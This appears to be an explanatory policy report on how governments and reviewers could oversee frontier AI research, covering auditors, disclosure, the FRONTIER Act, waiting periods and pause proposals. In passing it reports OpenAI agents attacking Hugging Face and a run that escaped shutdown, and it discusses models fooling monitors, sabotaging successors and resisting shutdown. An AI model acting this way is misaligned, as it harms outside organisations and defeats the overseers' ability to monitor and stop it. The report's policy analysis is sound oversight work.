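Developers currently choose their own evaluators. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money. Nonprofits that can raise money elsewhere can meet this requirement most easily. METR, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But even a financially independent evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants the developer to invite it back.

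Private auditors would usually need to be paid. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its plan for a federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) suggests several ways to protect auditors' independence. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors. The law would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that could come from one developer, rotate auditors, and restrict staff moves between auditing firms and the companies they examine.

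The cap would be hard to set in such a small industry. An auditor that earned equal fees from five developers would get 20% of its audit income from each, so it could not meet a 10% cap without other business. ARI accepts that the figure must suit the size of the market.

ARI would start with government examiners, because it thinks no healthy market for private auditors exists. Once there were enough accredited auditors for a particular risk, such as hacking, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government. Later the government would also assign a second auditor. The government would always do some examinations itself, and only the government could judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough.

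This order makes sense because two examinations of the same developer, one by someone it did not choose, would make a lenient auditor easier to spot. Staffing the first stage would be difficult. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, but the government would still be competing with companies that pay researchers very well.

### What happens when they disagree?

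Under the current agreements, METR or Apollo can publish its disagreement, but the developer can still proceed. Publication puts some pressure on the developer, especially one that markets itself on safety, but it would have little effect on a run due to finish before the report came out.

ARI would require each developer's framework to contain conditions for stopping. If the parties disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would halt by default until the dispute was resolved. In an emergency, a senior official could order an immediate halt. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

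A default halt gives the developer a strong reason to produce its evidence quickly, but it also lets one mistaken examiner idle a very expensive cluster. Competent reviewers often disagree, as they did at NeurIPS, so a rule like ARI's needs a second examiner and a deadline of days rather than months. Ethical disputes may need more time, but a committee can settle most of them before anyone has reserved the chips.

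### What could a developer tell, and to whom?

A reviewer's findings are only part of what a developer could disclose. Belfield lists eight things a company could share before a frontier training run:

- the expected start and end dates;
- the expected training compute;
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences and protections against tampering;
- the expected level of capability, and whether it will approach a risk threshold;
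- how the company will watch for surprises during training;
- the location, owner, size and main energy source of the computing cluster;
- the physical, personnel and cybersecurity precautions;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

The company already has this information, so Belfield thinks reporting it would cost little compared with the run. An official could also check the answers against each other. For example, the run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP described earlier would take 90 days on about 25,000 H100 chips. If a company reported the same compute and chips but a run of 30 days, at least one figure would be wrong.

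Belfield also hopes that schools and job centres could use the dates to prepare. This seems optimistic, since knowing when training ends would tell them little about what the model will be able to do or when anyone will be able to use it. The stronger reason to publish the testing plan is that people can later ask whether the testers got the six weeks they were promised.

Belfield leaves many of the choices between public and private disclosure open. A reasonable division, with some items from Charnock and colleagues, might look like this:

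| Stage | The public | The regulator | Trusted evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Whether the model may approach a risk threshold; who will test it and for how long | Dates, compute, cluster and security precautions | The safety case, with details of the data and methods |
| During training | Serious incidents, once publishing them is safe; long pauses | Incidents as they happen; thresholds reached; changes of plan | Checkpoints, logs and monitoring alerts |
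| During internal deployment | Kinds of work, general level of autonomy and main safeguards | How much work people review; the share of computing used internally | Transcripts, the training code and the monitors themselves |
| At release | Test results, known faults and the evaluators' conclusions | The full results and the history of internal use | The unredacted report, so that they can judge the redactions |

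### Disclosure about internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues are more specific than any current statute about what developers should disclose about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as researching new models or writing training data. Their recommendations cover models that customers can also use, because a public model can do just as much damage to the training code.

They ask about capabilities, including how the internal models relate to public ones, how they score on a few tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to them. They ask about usage, including what tasks the models do and whether they typically work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days. They also ask what proportion of changes to the frontier training code a human expert reviews. A regulator could probably learn more about the danger of inherited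 faults from that proportion than from any test score.

The safeguard questions cover whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors. The governance questions cover which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour. Developers would update the test scores after each major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

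Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. Reporting that a new model family exists could reveal a pretraining run long before release, and reporting a sudden shift of computing to internal work could push rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues would give sensitive figures to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements, and publish summaries, sometimes after a delay. They admit that this can't prevent damage to a company's reputation if an outsider finds its practices alarming, but the risk of that damage is a large part of the reason for disclosure.

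Developers sometimes publish facts about how they use AI in their own research, which makes it harder to accept their claims that such facts are too sensitive to disclose. Anthropic has published that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. If it can publish that figure, it can probably also publish roughly how much of its models' work people check.

### Quarterly reports on automated research

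ARI would make some of this compulsory. Its plan covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and file an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI took the idea from the quarterly and urgent reports that American companies already file for investors.

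The reports would rely on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing that AI systems use for autonomous work and the share of their output that a person examines. Developers' own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work the systems replaced, would only supplement these figures.

Suppose a developer reports in April that autonomous AI work uses 20% of its research computing and that people check half of the output. In July it reports 60% and 5%. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the regulator can see that the company is becoming less able to notice problems.

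A company could keep the second figure high by having tired engineers approve everything. ARI therefore also wants developers to report whether people can intervene before the work is used, whether they have the time and information to judge it, and whether the review process gives them real control. These answers would be much harder to audit than the percentages.

A quarter is also a long time in this field. In 2026, it took less than two months for OpenAI's agents to go from leaving each other messages to attacking another company. The four-day report is meant for sudden changes, but lawyers could spend weeks arguing over whether a change was "material".

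The public would see summaries of the section on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus periodic government reports that combine the developers' figures. With so few developers, it may be difficult to write a useful combined report without revealing individual companies' figures.

### Secrets worth keeping

Some secrecy helps everyone. A company can safely publish that it monitors its agents, but a list of the actions its monitors miss would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues note that such a list could also help a misaligned model, which might read about the safeguards meant to constrain it. Publishing details of training methods could help a less careful rival catch up.

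Sharing secrets with reviewers carries risks too. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government office holding every frontier developer's plans would be a more tempting target, so it would need security at least as good as the companies'.

The best compromise so far is to let an independent reviewer see the whole document and report on what the company removed. METR (2026) received Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed, among other things, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for the redactions. In an earlier review, METR had found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), METR had access to five passages missing from the public version,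 a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Readers still have to trust METR, but that is easier than trusting a company to judge its own omissions. The method works only if the reviewer is free to say that a redaction was unjustified, which METR and Redwood could not do after their summer work at OpenAI.

### Employees and incident reports as checks

A reviewer who sees only what the company provides may never discover that a report is false, but an employee might know. ARI would legally protect whistleblowers who disclose violations, and a tip could lead to a special examination. California's law already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

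OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is badly designed for confidential reporting. If an employee without prior approval contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore couldn't report that a manager had falsified a safety case without the company knowing. The private interviews that METR asked for would avoid this problem, and a law could guarantee them at every large developer.

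Incident reports provide a different check, because the victim often has its own records, as Hugging Face did. A regulator could compare those records with the developer's account. A lawsuit can also reveal what a company didn't disclose. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was only one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI will presumably dispute that description, but the case may give a court reason to examine the evidence.

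If every honest admission led to a fine, developers would stop looking for problems. ARI would punish knowingly false statements and missing records, protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith, and never penalise a truthful disclosure by itself. But developers could still face penalties for the conduct they disclosed, so they would still be tempted to hide serious violations.

### What part could the public play?

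Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate. He doesn't explain how people would have a say in research they can't see.

There is some evidence that Americans want stricter rules. Of more than 5,000 adults surveyed in August 2024 for the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. But the survey predates the incidents of 2026, and the question was about AI in general. Someone who wants more regulation may be thinking of deepfakes or jobs and have no opinion about training runs.

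A poll would be a poor way to set a limit on risk. Few people have a settled view on whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a break-in at another organisation is acceptable, and their answers would depend heavily on how the pollster described the benefits. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could do better if it had several days to question engineers, critics and people whose systems might be at risk. The panel would be too slow to judge each run, but it could recommend a limit for a class of runs, and a legislature could adopt or reject that limit. Lay members of an ethics board could then apply it to unusual projects.

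The public would need to see the developer's estimate of the risk and what independent reviewers thought of it. A law could require companies to publish that estimate while letting them keep the architecture and training methods secret.

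## What new rules for research have been proposed?

Several American proposals from 2026 would let a government stop a developer from training a model or using it internally. None had become law by December. Others would apply only when a developer wants to release a model, so they would do little about one that never leaves the company. The table starts with the proposals that would restrict research least.

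| Proposal | Trigger | Condition | Who decides | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus high AI revenue or spending | Tests, risk reports, an outside evaluator | A federal agency | Blocked models, fines for false statements | The company's own draft bill |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | The most capable models | Reasonable care against catastrophe | Commerce Secretary and courts | Blocked release | Talks stalled in September |
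| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Safety framework and audits; emergency suspension | Commerce Secretary | Up to $10 million per violation per day | In the House; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Perplexity and other evaluations | Sufficient safeguards before going further | Developers, under shared standards | None stated | Company statement |
| Amodei's five principles | New frontier models | Risk assessment, tests, a waiting period | Government | Blocked training, internal use or release | Essay; Anthropic is trying some parts |
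| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development | A pause until rules exist; no superintelligence ever | A new federal department | Closure of the company, up to 20 years in prison | Introduced in September |
| Scher's international agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | A halt until development is safe | A coalition led by the US and China | Prohibitions in national law | Research proposal |

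American bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so when the new Congress meets in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump said in September that existing powers over technology companies were adequate, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026).

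### Proposals that act mainly at release

*US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed mandatory safety tests, using the Federal Aviation Administration as his example. Anthropic's framework from the same month would require a risk report at least every six months and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from picking a lenient one. While the power Amodei wanted applies to releases, the framework's security rules would protect a model's weights before release.

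In September, three senators discussed a broader duty that would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could have blocked the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could have challenged the decision in court. The Commerce Secretary could also have demanded proof of reasonable care and sent auditors to test products, according to Reuters, which could not establish what "reasonable" would mean.

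A duty of care might apply to training indirectly. Developers design a model largely by training it, so an auditor who wanted proof of reasonable care could ask how the company had contained the model during training. The senators had not published a text that would settle whether the duty applied this way. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Thune and Cruz's party then lost its Senate majority.

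A government power to block releases would not affect the imagined company described earlier, which has its model write the training code for its successor from May to September 2027 and never sells access to that model. The government would have nothing to block until the successor was ready.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI law in June and then split it into separate bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The most important for research is the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

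Much of the bill resembles California's SB 53, but it fills some of the gaps. Large developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would have to report incidents including unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. A company would therefore have to report the theft of its weights immediately, rather than only after somebody had died. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack too, if the models involved were large enough.

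Section 8 reaches furthest into research. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
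2. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must make a written finding. The final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes a fresh finding.
3. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court.
4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed.

A developer that ignored a final order for all 90 days could owe $900 million for a single violation, so even a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run would have good reason to obey. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

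But the Secretary could seldom use this power. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is about the same as California's, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The Hugging Face attack did far less harm than that, and few people would have predicted a catastrophe. Information would also arrive slowly, because the licensed independent verification organisation that the largest developers would have to retain would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. In September, OpenAI's model was on the internet for about two and a half hours before somebody shut down the run. The emergency power is better suited to a company that knows about a danger and refuses to stop.

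The definitions are also open to dispute. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations. Halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, training has used only 7.5 × 10^25, so the developer could argue that the model is not yet a frontier model and that the Secretary cannot suspend its training. A court might reject that argument, because the bill covers developers that have merely "initiated the training", but the sponsors could easily remove the doubt.

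The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training brought dangerous models below the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The verification organisations would also have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to ethical review. A safety case is not enough to decide this, because it covers only the risk. Under the bill, applicants would provide the technical qualifications of their staff, but engineers have no special ability to weigh a new antibiotic against the chance of a disaster. The test also does not consider who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

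The bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The June draft went further and would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, though not how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). This would have divided power along Andrew Ng's distinction between a technology and its applications, leaving research to Congress.

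Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act since the election. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would override only weaker state laws and require companies to disclose any recursive self-improvement and have it audited. Recursive self-improvement means that AI does most of the work of building better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

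Representative Ted Lieu plans a narrower safety requirement. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), his AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. An inspector could test compliance by timing a shutdown drill. OpenAI's run failed to stop automatically in September, so some developers may not yet have a working switch.

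### Law or an agreement between companies

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed requiring developers to show better safeguards before building much more capable models. By then, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to act much earlier than he had wanted in June. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), two developments over the summer had convinced him that AI progress had to slow down: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

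Amodei outlines a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
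- Companies could not train or deploy increasingly capable models without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block training and internal use as well as releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Under the first two elements, a developer could apparently start a training run once it had completed its assessment, unless the government objected. The fifth element is closer to a licence, because a developer that reached a capability threshold would have to show better safeguards before continuing. *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licences in 2023, but Amodei is now asking for something similar as the head of a company that would need one.

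In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and he would not exempt a company from liability merely because it had complied with the law. This matters for research because a regulator could approve a safety case that later proved wrong. The victim of a break-in could then still sue if the developer had been careless.

OpenAI proposed two principles. First, limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people should change as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. These limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Second, developers should cross each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor the model. A model's perplexity, along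 with other evaluations, would help determine when it had reached a threshold.

The proposals differ mainly in who would decide. Amodei wants a law that lets the government stop a training run. OpenAI wants developers to work together on common standards. Its statement names no regulator or penalty but does not rule out legislation.

An agreement could take effect sooner than a law and might include foreign developers that American regulators cannot easily reach. But it would bind only the companies that joined, and OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards would require some judgement, so a company in a hurry could interpret them leniently. Competitors that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law. According to Infobae, Amodei thought in September that the US government would have to grant an exemption before companies could coordinate their pace. A law would not require companies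 to make a deal with one another.

OpenAI also writes, under its first principle, that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Standards written by developers would be an odd way for society to decide this, because it is not an engineering question.

### How a waiting period would work

Anthropic CEO Amodei suggests requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new, significantly more capable frontier model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

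Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. In AI, the chain reaction is that each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one.

Simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Suppose that a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the model the staff already have, and that the company must wait *w* days before using it. In those *w* days, the staff do an amount of work that would have taken them *w*/*s* days with the new model. The wait therefore delays the next model by

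*w* − *w*/*s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The formula assumes that the company would otherwise use the new model fully from the first day, that everyone obeys the rule, and that developing the next model takes longer than the wait. It also assumes that the new model speeds up all the work, but a training run takes weeks or months however much the model helps the staff, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

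The value of *s* is easy to overestimate. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reported. That figure compares AI-assisted research with unaided work, whereas *s* compares a new model with the one before it. If the old model already made research 1.6 times as fast as unaided work, and the new one makes it twice as fast, *s* is only 2/1.6, or 1.25. At that value, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the next model by about three days.

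A wait has a much larger effect if AI comes to do most of the research. Suppose the next model needs 300 days of work at the old speed, and work continues at that speed during a 60-day wait. With a speed-up of 1.5, the model takes 200 days without the wait and 220 days with it, which is 10% longer. With a speed-up of 10, it takes 30 days without the wait and 84 days with it. A fixed wait would therefore hardly slow a company at first, but it would later prevent the company from producing a new generation every month.

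The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has made more detailed estimates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to the rule throughout. These are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

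Lifland calculates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement may still have been worthwhile, because a delay is most useful when people have something specific to do with the time. Anthropic said the postponement helped it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

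If the imagined company had to wait 60 days from 1 May, its researchers couldn't use the model to work on its successor until the end of June. Evaluators would have two months to look for hidden faults before the model wrote any training code. This benefit is speculative because there is still no public example of a model damaging its successor. It is also speculative to assume that two weeks of testing would find such a fault.

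A developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Ten updates that each raise a score by 5% raise it by 63% in total, but the developer could claim that no single update made the model "significantly" more capable. To prevent this, a regulator could compare each version with the last one that completed the wait.

It is also hard to say which uses improve a future model. For example, an engineer might ask the new model to fix a bug in a safety monitor that shares code with the training system. Amodei's rule restricts only capabilities work, so safety research could continue. But companies would be tempted to label borderline projects as safety work, so somebody would have to read the logs to check. Anthropic's 14-day trial could at least show how often its staff ask for exceptions.

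### Bans on superintelligence and self-improvement

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, as well as the destruction of any superintelligence. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which gave the bill little chance in Congress. Some current employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

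The pause would end as soon as the agency was ready, but Congress could leave the agency without money or staff for years.

The definition of superintelligence is a more serious problem. The sponsors' summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Amodei already writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Read literally, the summary's definition might extend the ban to models that people use every day, and the agency would have to supervise their destruction. The sponsors' press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition, a system that exceeds human performance across "most" domains. Companies and individuals would need to know which definition applies,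 because companies could face closure and individuals could face 20 years in prison.

Crowell & Moring describe two further plans to restrict automated AI research. Representative Ro Khanna intends to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, and impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban recursive self-improvement altogether.

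Rules limiting the automation of AI research would have to define how much automation is too much. Amodei says that Anthropic and other companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model would design and train its successor with no human involvement or understanding. A ban on every use of AI in AI research would stop ordinary programming with AI, while a ban on full automation would permit almost everything short of it. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because regulators do not have to set such a limit.

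Casar responded to Amodei's alternative by saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This is a fair complaint about Anthropic's voluntary measures, but Amodei's essay itself proposed a law.

### A pause by international agreement

Lifland supports a waiting period but thinks it would provide far too little time. He believes that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, and that a purely American rule cannot be enough because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China.

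The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

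The group also favours limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, rather than blocking models that pass a threshold unless they have better safeguards. Lifland thinks judgements about risk are bound to be contested at present because the science of assessing it is so immature. With a limit on computing power, the regulator would not have to make those judgements, but the limit would restrict harmless experiments as well as dangerous ones.

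Lifland would accept, for example, the agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI applications that are safe. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

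A cap on training runs would not be enough by itself. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 243 times that size would have when the agreement began. The countries would have to keep lowering the cap or prevent researchers from finding more efficient methods, so the plan also covers research.

The cap is the easier part to verify. Large runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could track the chips and visit data centres to check how operators were using them. But a researcher can test an idea for a better algorithm on a few chips and describe it in a short document. Inspectors could interview researchers, protect informants and watch for experts who suddenly stop publishing, but a determined government could probably hide a small team. In the United States, a ban on sharing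 algorithms would also raise the First Amendment problems that Mark and Scher describe.

In September, Amodei also proposed an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and considered just at the edge of what was possible, according to Infobae. Such a limit would be difficult to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos using satellites. Satellites can also find large data centres, but their images don't show whether a model inside is answering customers or writing its successor's training code.

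Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

The first reason is strong against a pause by the United States alone, because the country would give up its lead for a chance at negotiations. It is much weaker against an agreement that includes China, if each side can verify the other's compliance. The argument about benefits applies to any pause, because people with diseases that AI might help cure would wait longer for treatment. Its weight depends on how likely a catastrophe is, the point on which Amodei and Lifland disagree most.

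Amodei gives little evidence for his belief that companies can build powerful AI safely. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, but neither can prove his case. thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part.
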